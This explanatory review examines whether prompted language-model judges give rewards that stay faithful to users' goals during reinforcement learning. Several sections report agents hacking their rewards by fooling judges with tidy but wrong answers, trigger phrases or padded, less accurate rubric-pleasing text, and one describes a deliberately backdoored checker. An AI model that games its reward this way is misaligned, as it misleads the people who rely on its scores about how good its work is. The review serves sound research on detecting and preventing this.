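# Whether Rewards from a Prompted Language Model Stay True to the User's Objective When an Agent Is Trained on Them

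## How a prompted language model becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, for example by playing a move, answering a question, or working through a task with software tools, and then receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the user wants, so someone has to turn the user's wishes into that number.

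A reward is easy to define in chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0. It is much harder to define for a user who wants an agent to negotiate a salary in a "versatile" way. Previously, such a user had to either write a formula for versatility by hand or label a great many negotiations as good or bad and train a separate model to predict the labels. Labeling and training are expensive and must be repeated for each user with different tastes.

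A third option is to use a large language model. The user describes the behaviour in ordinary words, and the language model scores a record of what the agent did against that description. A language model used this way is a judge, and its score, which becomes the agent's reward, is the judge reward. The judge reward stands in for the user's objective, meaning what the user wants from the agent whether or not the prompt captures it. To test how well it does this, researchers need a true reward, which is the best independent measure of the objective they can get, such as a known answer or a careful human assessment.

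### The 2023 experiments

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, introduced the idea and tried it out with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The user writes their instructions once, before training starts. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a negotiation from the first offer to the final split. To score an episode, the researchers join four pieces of text into one prompt:

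1. a description of the task;
2. the user's objective, either as a few examples or as a short description;
3. the episode itself, which a small hand-written program converts into text;
4. a question asking whether the agent's behaviour in the episode meets the objective.

A second hand-written program, the parser, looks for "Yes" or "No" in GPT-3's reply and turns it into 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips the episode. The training algorithm uses the 1 or 0 to update the agent's weights (the adjustable numbers inside its neural network), and the agent plays another episode. GPT-3's own weights do not change. The agents here were small neural networks choosing among a few moves, but the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and any agent whose behaviour can be put into text.

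Kwon and colleagues tested the loop on three tasks. One was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent played the second player on behalf of users with different ideas of fairness. One user would reject anything under 30% of the money, another anything under 60%, and a third anything but an even split. The prompt contained either ten example decisions labelled as desirable or not, or a single example with a short explanation, but never stated the threshold. Removing the explanation from the single-example prompt lowered the accuracy of GPT-3's labels by about 32% on average.

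The second task used four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with four possible outcomes. The user gave no examples and only named a well-known idea, such as equality or the greatest total welfare.

The third task was a longer negotiation called DealOrNoDeal, in which the agent, Alice, bargains with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls that each of them values differently. Users wanted Alice to negotiate in a particular style. A versatile Alice never makes the same proposal twice, a stubborn one keeps repeating it, a competitive one ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends with fewer. The prompt described the style through three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a brief reason.

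For all three tasks, the researchers also coded the user's objective as an exact rule. They used this rule only to check how often GPT-3's labels agreed with it (labelling accuracy) and how often the trained agent's behaviour satisfied it (agent accuracy).

| Task | Labelling accuracy of GPT-3 | Accuracy of agent trained on GPT-3's labels | Accuracy of agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
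| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Two-player games | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the middle row, the agent did much better than its judge, GPT-3, because the two were scored differently. GPT-3 had to pick out the outcomes that fitted the idea, and a single wrong one reduced its score for that game to zero. The agent only had to settle on one correct outcome, so a judge with an incomplete list could still train it properly.

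An agent can also turn out much worse than the accuracy of its labels suggests. For the versatile style, Kwon and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a small model they had trained on the same three examples. The two labelled about equally well, but the small model did so by answering "no" 96% of the time, when about 70% of the negotiations were not versatile. An agent that almost never receives a reward has very little to learn from, and the agent trained on the small model's labels did far worse. When the much smaller GPT-2 replaced GPT-3, labelling accuracy was 15% lower on average and agent accuracy 49% lower. So even in these simple settings, the share of correct labels was a poor guide to the quality of the agent.

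The 0.84 in the last row is also below the highest possible score. Agents trained on the true reward for the competitive style ended more of their negotiations without a deal, which gives both sides zero points and so fails the rule. The gap between 0.80 and 0.84 is small partly because the task was hard to learn with any reward.

### What "well-aligned" meant

Kwon and colleagues describe their agents as "well-aligned with the user's objectives", but in most of their results a rule in code stands in for the user. On average, a competitive Alice finished about 2.9 points ahead of Bob and a push-over Alice about 2.9 points behind, so the agents had clearly learned different behaviour. These scores don't measure whether a person who asked for a competitive negotiator would have been happy with that Alice.

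A pilot study with ten people came closer to answering it. Each participant chose a style, either from the list or one of their own such as "polite" or "ambitious", without knowing how the researchers defined any of them. They then picked three example negotiations, said whether each showed the style, and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on those answers and a second agent on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. Participants rated how well each agent matched their chosen style over ten test negotiations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

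The difference is large, and it came from real people whose objectives nobody had written down as a rule. But the comparison was with an agent trained to do the opposite. It shows that three examples and a few sentences push the agent in the right direction. We can't infer much from it about how close the agent gets, and 3.72 out of 5 is a fair amount below the maximum.

A further limit, more important for anyone planning to train an agent hard on a judge's scores, is that the agent in the two simpler tasks couldn't come up with a new kind of behaviour that GPT-3 would mislabel. The researchers collected GPT-3's labels for these tasks in advance to save on queries. The Ultimatum Game had labels for 50 proposals, each of which the agent could only accept or reject, and the two-player games had four outcomes each. The agent could still reach an outcome that GPT-3 had mislabelled, but only within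 these fixed sets.

Only the negotiation task left room for that, since a conversation could run to 100 steps and GPT-3 was part of the training loop. Even there the room was limited, because Alice had just five kinds of move (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) and couldn't write anything that might impress or confuse the judge. Training also made only one pass over 250 bargaining situations. These experiments are good evidence that prompting a judge can train an agent to follow a user's wishes, but weak evidence that the judge's reward stays accurate when an agent is optimized hard against it.

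### The judges in use now

Today the agent is usually a language model itself, and it produces free text. The judges have also become more varied. They differ mainly in what they receive besides the agent's output and in whether they are separate models from the agent.

One common arrangement gives the judge a reference answer to compare outputs with. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes prompting an earlier Qwen model to score outputs in this way. A language model is less likely than a strict rule-based checker to reject a correct answer because of its format. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) extends the method to open-ended requests that have no single right answer. Its developers still pair each request with a reference answer, and they trained a judge to return −1 if an output is worse than the reference, 0 if it is similar, and 1 if it is better.

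A reference answer constrains a judge less than an answer key does. In the prompt for such a judge in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the reference is only extra context, and the judge must still rate the whole response. How much the reference constrains the judge therefore depends on the prompt's wording.

A reference-free judge scores an output using only the request and the output itself. In the simplest version, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses as a baseline, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, and training rescales it to between 0 and 1. Reference-free judges are the easiest kind to set up because nobody has to write reference answers, and for many requests they are the only kind available.

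Rewards from a prompted language model can work well over a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares agents that trained for 100 steps on mathematics and differed only in their reward. The starting model solved 72.2% of a set of 500 problems. An agent with a reference-free judge reached 76.8%, and one whose reward came from the answer key reached 76.9%. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so the gain came from the judge. On harder competition problems, the judge's agent did better than the answer-key agent on the 2024 set (16.5% against 14.4%) and worse on the 2025 set (10.8% against 13.1%). However, an agent has less time to find a judge's weak points in 100 steps than in a full training run.

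A third kind, the rubric judge, checks an output against a list of written criteria one at a time. In the simplest case, the reward is the share of criteria met. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trains an agent on multi-step tasks this way and argues that small factual criteria leave the judge less to interpret than a general question about quality. Rubric judging is also cheap. In a demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored a small agent against about seven yes-or-no criteria per request, and the judging for 50 training steps cost around $12. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then fell back. A judge from another company graded fresh outputs from the agent before and after training, and its scores also suggested improvement, but the result was inconclusive.

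Finally, a model can judge itself. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several answers to a creative writing task or open-ended question, then ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot also keeps updating the judge during training, using tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgement on other tasks is partly grounded in facts. In *AudioRSI* (2026), which applies self-judging to reasoning about sound, the judge is a copy of the agent's own weights, and each candidate's score is its average result against the other candidates. DeepSeek seems to do the same on tasks that are hard to verify, where the agent serves as its own judge according to a secondary account, *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026). Self-judging removes the need for a second model, but the judge probably shares the agent's mistaken beliefs.

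*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the non-profit institute Ai2, shows how these pieces fit together in one training run. A program checks mathematics answers against the known answers, and code has to pass tests. The judge, an openly available model called Qwen3 32B, scores general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 training prompts. It has a reference answer for some requests but not for others. The published prompt instructs it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and give a score from 1 to 10. When there is a reference answer, any valid variation on it can still earn full marks.

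### From eight scores to a changed agent

Most of these systems train on the scores using GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO compares several outputs for the same request and reinforces the ones that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek lists it among the training methods for its V4 models, and the Olmo team built their own version.

Suppose the agent is asked to summarise a contract. It writes eight summaries, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.6, from each score, which leaves the best summary with +0.3, the next two with +0.1, the middle two with zero, and the last three with −0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. It then changes the agent's weights to make text like the first summary more likely and text like the last three less likely, with larger changes for larger differences. (The original method also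 divides by the spread of the scores, but the Olmo team dropped this step because it gave too much weight to very easy and very hard questions.) If all eight scores are the same, the agent learns nothing from the group.

Only the differences within a group count, so a judge that scores every summary 0.2 too high does no harm. Harm comes from overrating one kind of output. Suppose the summary that scored 0.9 mentions a reassuring clause that isn't in the contract, and a careful lawyer would have given it 0.2. GRPO then reinforces that summary more than any other, along with whatever features raised its score. In the next group, more of the eight summaries are likely to contain invented clauses, so the judge has to score more of the outputs it scores least accurately.

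A full run repeats this many times. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model trained for 1,400 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, or about 717,000 scored outputs. If chat still made up one fifth of these, the judge scored about 140,000. By comparison, the Ultimatum Game agent in 2023 had 50 proposals.

Best-of-n selection uses the same eight scores without any training. The system draws eight summaries, keeps the one that scored 0.9 and discards the rest. Moonshot, for example, reports some of Kimi K2's software repair results this way, with an internal checker choosing among several attempts. If the judge is wrong, the user gets a bad summary, but the agent's weights don't change, so the mistake doesn't carry over to the next request. Drawing more summaries still raises the risk of a bad choice, because the judge is much more likely to badly overrate at least one summary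 among 800 than among eight.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the judge reward without raising the true reward. The agent doesn't need to intend this, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists typical forms, which include padding answers, agreeing with the user, and making up plausible reasoning. It also notes that when an AI judge replaces human raters, the agent trains towards one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots.

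Moonshot wrote some of Kimi K2's rubrics to prevent reward hacking, and added a separate check for outputs that include a false claim to have followed an instruction. The Qwen team says it uses rule-based rewards where it can, partly because they resist reward hacking.

Reward hacking and real improvement look the same in the data from a training run. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the scores from both chat judges rose clearly during training, the outputs grew longer, and the Olmo team took the training curves as a sign of better overall quality. They may well be right, since the model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 50.6 to 52.1 over the same stage. But AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, and an agent that was only getting better at earning high scores from judges could have produced the same curves.

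## What has to be shown, and why a good test score does not show it

The judge reward can rise without the true reward rising for two reasons. The written criteria may miss something the user wants, so an output can meet all of them and still be poor. Or the criteria may be sound but the judge may misapply them, for instance by crediting a medical answer with a warning it doesn't contain. A better judge helps only with the second problem, since it would apply flawed criteria more reliably without correcting them.

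In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately. They trained a small open model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. During training, a panel of three stronger models from different companies scored the agent's answers against the same rubrics the judge used, so any difference between the panel's scores and the judge's had to come from how they applied the criteria. To look for faults in the criteria, the researchers also asked strong judges to compare answers without any rubric.

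When the judge was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly strong model, its scores and the panel's rose together, so it was mostly applying the criteria as the panel would. But judges without the rubric preferred the answers the model had given before training. After training, the model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the raters in this comparison were language models, which is a reason for some caution. Still, a developer who had checked only the judge would have found little wrong with this run.

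### The claim to establish

The judge reward can be trusted only if the true reward rises when the judge reward rises. Evidence for this can be inadequate in several ways.

The check has to use new tasks, because an agent may learn answers or tricks that work only on its training tasks. It also has to cover more than one training run, because whether an agent finds a weakness in its judge is partly chance. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the same training with five different random seeds and found reward hacking in three of the five runs.

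The amount of optimisation matters just as much. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a language model on very simple rewards, one of which was the number of words in the answer, and treated a large reward model's score as the true reward. When they rewarded length, the true reward rose with the word count for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps, then fell while the word count kept rising up to step 5,000. An earlier study had found that rewarding length worked well, and Kim and Seo suspect this was because it stopped at 400 steps. They count a reward as successful only if the true reward keeps rising with it from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) to the next.

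The check must also cover qualities that the criteria leave out, or it will miss the kind of loss that Mahmoud and colleagues found. So the full claim is that the true reward rises with the judge reward on new tasks, across training runs, at the amount of optimisation the developer will use, and without losses in those qualities. A test score measures only how often the judge agrees with people or an answer key on a fixed set of outputs.

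### A judge reward that rose alone

The claim failed badly in Zhou's main experiment. The agent was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and the tasks came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known numerical answers. In each round, the agent answered 128 training questions four times each. The same model then acted as a reference-free judge and accepted or rejected each answer. Where a question had both accepted and rejected answers, Zhou paired them and trained the agent with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Training on self-judged answers is a form of self-play.

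After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key on 1,319 test questions. Neither the judge nor the training had used that key. Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the answers and 21% were right. After training, averaged over three runs, it accepted 94% and 20% were right.

DPO itself might have caused this, so Zhou ran a control with the same algorithm and data but used answers that matched the known solution as the preferred ones. In this comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised acceptance by 14 percentage points with no gain in accuracy. Training on the matching answers raised accuracy by about 3 points and changed the gap between acceptance and accuracy by at most a point, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts.

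The agent's mistakes had also changed. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it wrong answers from before and after one round of training, on a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers had hardly changed. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, and they were tidily laid out with faulty arithmetic. The later wrong answers also fooled judges from other developers, though far less often when a judge had to give its own answer first.

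Zhou deliberately suppressed the agent's reasoning, which limits what anyone can infer from the 94% and 20%. The agent's thinking mode was off, and it had to reply in a fixed format with a final answer and a brief trace. This kept accuracy low on problems that the same model can mostly solve. When Zhou let the agents reason, they got 76% to 88% of problems right before training, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the agent answered truthfully 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were right.

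So the headline gap is not typical of a capable agent on easy problems. But accuracy can be low even without such a restriction. On recent programming problems, a smaller Qwen model that reasoned normally solved about 30%, and its own judging overstated this by 27.5 points before any training. Developers also have good reason to train an agent on tasks it often fails, because it has more to learn from them.

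### Where the gap comes from

Simple arithmetic explains why accuracy matters so much. The judge accepts two kinds of answer, right ones at its true-positive rate and wrong ones at its false-positive rate:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the judge–truth gap. The false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects, is 1 minus the true-positive rate, so:

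**gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate**

Zhou's starting figures were an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a true-positive rate of 0.964. The judge therefore accepted about 0.716 of all answers, made up of 0.201 that were right (0.209 × 0.964) and 0.515 that were wrong (0.791 × 0.651). More than two thirds of the answers it accepted were wrong. The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy was about 0.507, which is the share of answers wrongly accepted (0.515) minus the share wrongly rejected (0.209 × 0.036).

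The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and false negatives only make the gap smaller. At the starting accuracy, this ceiling was 0.791, and training brought the gap to 0.735. In a test where the agent could reason and got 83.6% right at the start, the ceiling was 0.164 and the gap after training was 0.086.

The ceiling holds for any judge because it follows from the definitions. It is useful to a developer who knows that the agent already gets nearly everything right, provided that this accuracy was measured on the tasks in question and captures what the user cares about. An agent that gives 95% correct answers may still be getting ruder or vaguer, and a ceiling calculated from correctness doesn't limit that.

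Zhou's result needs the same qualification, because about 0.51 of the final gap of 0.74 existed before training, which added roughly 0.23. Before training, the judge agreed with the answer key on only about 48% of the agent's answers, so even a quick test on those answers would have shown that the judge was unreliable. The experiment shows that training can sharply raise a judge's false-positive rate, but not that a judge with a good test score will fail.

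### How optimisation gets past a good score

The runs in which Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, provide better evidence on that point. On medical answers from the untrained agent, this judge agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of criteria. Many developers would accept that level of agreement, especially since GPT-4o-mini was much cheaper to run than the strong judge.

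Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the weaker judge had newly begun to credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. The judge reward kept climbing almost to the last checkpoint, but the agent's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits, with no upward trend. The test score distinguished the better judge from the worse one but did not show that the weaker judge's errors would multiply during training.

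Optimisation makes a test score less reliable in two ways. It changes the agent, so the judge scores outputs unlike those in the test. Errors that were rare in the test also become common in training, as with the invented contract clauses.

Imagine an agent that gets 10% of hard questions right and begins 5% of its answers, whether or not they are right, with the words "I have checked this carefully". Its judge is correct about everything except that it accepts any answer with this opening. A test on the agent's outputs would find the judge wrong on just 4.5% of them. But the judge accepts only 14.5% of answers, so nearly a third of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training reinforces the opening along with the sound reasoning, and the opening is much easier to learn because it works on every question. Suppose the agent ends up using it every time and gets no better at the questions. The judge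 then accepts every answer although only 10% are right, so its accuracy has fallen from 95.5% to 10% even though the judge itself has not changed.

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built something close to this, in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi (2026) include in *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies. The agents learned arithmetic tasks from a checker designed to accept wrong answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of right answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. Agents did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the agent initially used the trigger and how much it gained by doing so, and an overall error rate measures neither.

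Random errors are far less harmful. Gupta and Joshi explain that errors unrelated to the output's content shrink the training signal in proportion to the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. As long as this difference is above zero, the signal still points in the right direction on average. In an experiment they review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance varies. For Zhou's judge, the difference at the start was 0.964 − 0.651, or 0.313. If its errors had been random, the agent should have learned slowly in the right direction. It didn't, which suggests that the errors depended on features the agent could learn to produce.

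An optimiser can find such features even when it changes only a prompt rather than a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes one prompt change that raised a score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording, while precision at finding defects stayed the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) attributes this kind of result to the fact that it is easier to raise a score by imitating the right vocabulary than by being precise.

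A test set that contains none of the agent's own outputs is an even weaker guide. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead when the agent's outputs differ from the benchmark's. In experiments with learned reward models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much the language model improved, so choosing the reward model with the best score could mean choosing a worse one for training.

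Low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which is how far the trained agent falls short of the best agent the same training could have produced. The average weights each kind of output by how often it appeared in the test, and training changes how often the agent produces each kind. In the imaginary example, an agent trained on rewards with an average error of 4.5% might not improve at all.

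### What older theory says about prompted judges

Most of the theory in this area predates prompted judges or doesn't cover them. It often concerns learned reward models, which are networks trained on thousands of comparisons between outputs to predict which output people prefer. Only some of its conclusions hold regardless of where the reward comes from.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard picture of the problem. Human labels were too expensive for the measurements the researchers wanted, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose at first and then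 fell.

To measure optimisation, they used the KL divergence between the trained agent and its starting point. For each output the trained agent might write, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained agent's outputs. With *d* as its square root, these formulas fitted the true reward *R*, measured from the starting agent:

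- best-of-n selection: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain shrinks. For best-of-n, the reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

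Their explanation for the fall is still useful. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise, but the true reward still rises, so a fall must have another cause. They thought the main one was outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

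The formulas don't transfer directly to a prompted judge. Gao and colleagues measured α and β for a family of reward models trained on the same labels, and a developer who writes a prompt for an existing model has no such family to measure. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer can use that result to decide how far to optimise against a reward model trained on a known number of comparisons, but a prompted judge has no such number.

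The true reward may not rise and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the truth, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an imperfect reward can also bring steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. In Zhou's runs, accuracy stayed flat, so a developer who waits for a visible fall in the true reward may never see one.

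Gao and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect a gap between the large model's labels and what people want. They treated those labels as the true reward, so they measured only how far the small model departed from them. The undetected gap is much like the one between a rubric and what the user means.

#### Can any imperfect reward be safe?

A reward that agents can't hack might make all this measuring unnecessary. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of rewards as hackable if they rank any two ways of behaving in opposite orders. Suppose a robot's owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is the opposite of the owner's ranking. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom leaves out the kitchen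 but never reverses the owner's ranking, so it is unhackable for a robot that makes a fixed choice of rooms.

This safety disappears once an agent can choose between behaviours at random. Suppose the judge reward and the true reward agree on the best and worst behaviour. An agent can mix these two in any proportion, so for any third behaviour, one mixture has the same judge reward and one has the same true reward. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the third behaviour on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. The pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every behaviour identically or one of them is constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds for much narrower sets of behaviour, including the set of behaviours that already earn nearly the highest possible reward.

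They also show that imperfect but unhackable rewards exist when the agent has only a finite list of behaviours, a theorem that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates with a correction. The theorem is of little help here, because a language model samples its words from probabilities that training can adjust continuously.

The proofs assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text of limited length meets these assumptions if the state includes everything written so far, and the proofs don't depend on how the reward was made. So practically every prompted judge is hackable in this sense. But the definition is very strict, because it counts even a reversal that no training run would ever reach, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds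 for any amount of optimisation.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a more practical definition of reward hacking. They consider a stand-in reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a starting agent. Hacking occurs if optimising the stand-in leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In their example, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck.

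They also prove a lower bound on the true reward. With both gains in standard deviations of the starting agent's rewards, and *r* for the correlation at the start:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (judge gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Here χ² is another measure of how far the agent has moved, and it penalises much more heavily than KL divergence any outputs that the starting agent would almost never have produced. If *r* is 0.8, the judge reward has risen by one standard deviation and χ² is 1, then the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is instead about 2.8 or more, with the other values unchanged, the bound no longer guarantees any rise in the true reward.

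The bound does not require a learned reward, so it also holds for a fixed prompted judge. To use it, someone has to measure the correlation on the starting agent's outputs and then estimate χ², which is difficult for long texts. If the correlation is weak, the bound guarantees very little. Zhou's figures imply that the correlation between verdict and truth fell from about 0.28 before training to about 0.09 afterwards, which is the kind of breakdown that Laidlaw and colleagues describe. Yet accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so this barely counts as hacking by their definition. It is still a bad result for a user who has paid for training and been told that 94% of answers are now right, because accuracy has not improved.

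#### Whether staying close to the start is enough

A common safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, to keep the agent near its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the true reward plus an error, and find that whether the penalty works depends on how often the error is enormous. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

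The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one output in a million earns a mistaken score of 1,000. An agent that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08, and the rest of its outputs can stay as they were. With still more extreme errors, the gain can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the true reward stays flat.

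This can't happen with a judge that scores from 0 to 1, because an output produced 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. Kwa and colleagues themselves name bounded rewards as a way to prevent it. (They also tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails.)

Their reassuring result doesn't apply here either. They prove that loosening the penalty can raise the true reward as high as one likes if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. This requires a true reward with no upper limit, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. The errors of a yes-or-no judge also can't be independent of the truth, because it can only overrate wrong answers and underrate right ones.

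A small KL divergence is not necessarily safe either, even when the score is bounded. Before training, about 51.5% of the answers in Zhou's experiment were wrong but acceptable to the judge. On a question where that average held, an agent could earn a perfect judge reward by giving only such answers, and none would be right. The KL divergence would be the natural logarithm of 1/0.515, or about 0.66. Best-of-n selection with eight samples already reaches about 1.2 by the formula that Gao and colleagues use. A limit on KL divergence that left the agent any room to improve would also allow this failure.

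## Checking that the written criteria say what the user wants

A developer can look for faults in the criteria before any training, with only some sample answers and people to read them. The faults arise as the user's objective is turned into a number. The user describes the objective in a sentence or two, and a person or, increasingly, a language model expands the description into yes-or-no questions for a judge. The judge's verdicts are then weighted and combined into a single reward.

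Suppose a health website wants short, accurate answers to readers' questions. One reader asks whether ibuprofen is safe with high blood pressure, and the rubric for this question has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 |
| Advises the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist | 3 |
| Contains a false medical statement | −2 |

A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. Let *w* be a criterion's weight, and let *g* be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues then define the reward as:

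**reward = (sum of *w* × *g* over positive weights + sum of |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over negative weights) ÷ sum of all |*w*|**

An answer earns points for each good thing it includes and each bad thing it leaves out, and its final score is between 0 and 1.

A two-sentence answer says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that paracetamol is usually a better choice. It earns 5 points for the warning, 0 of 3 for advice to see a doctor, and 2 for containing nothing false, so its reward is 7/10, or 0.7. A six-paragraph answer includes both the warning and the advice, but also falsely claims that taking ibuprofen with food stops it from raising blood pressure. Its reward is (5 + 3 + 0)/10, or 0.8. Training would favour the longer, worse answer even though the judge applied every criterion correctly.

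Changing the penalty from −2 to −4 puts the short answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.67. But at −10, a blank page outscores the long answer, 0.56 to 0.44, because it contains nothing false. The rubric also has no criterion for length, although the website asked for short answers, and it deducts the same amount for one false statement as for ten.

### What one set of rubrics left out

Something similar happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with their stronger judge. Their panel preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of 500 questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained agent on 78.4% when it did not.

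The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics caused this. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these questions by what each one required. Criteria for things to include, such as a particular fact or a list of symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for things to avoid, including false statements, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is understandable, since rubric writers can list facts that a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead.

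The trained agent improved on the criteria that carried most of the weight, which were those for things to include. Its score on these rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the rating for safety fell slightly. Answers nearly tripled in length. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for inclusion tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The agent seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

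Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train another agent on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each set-up only once.
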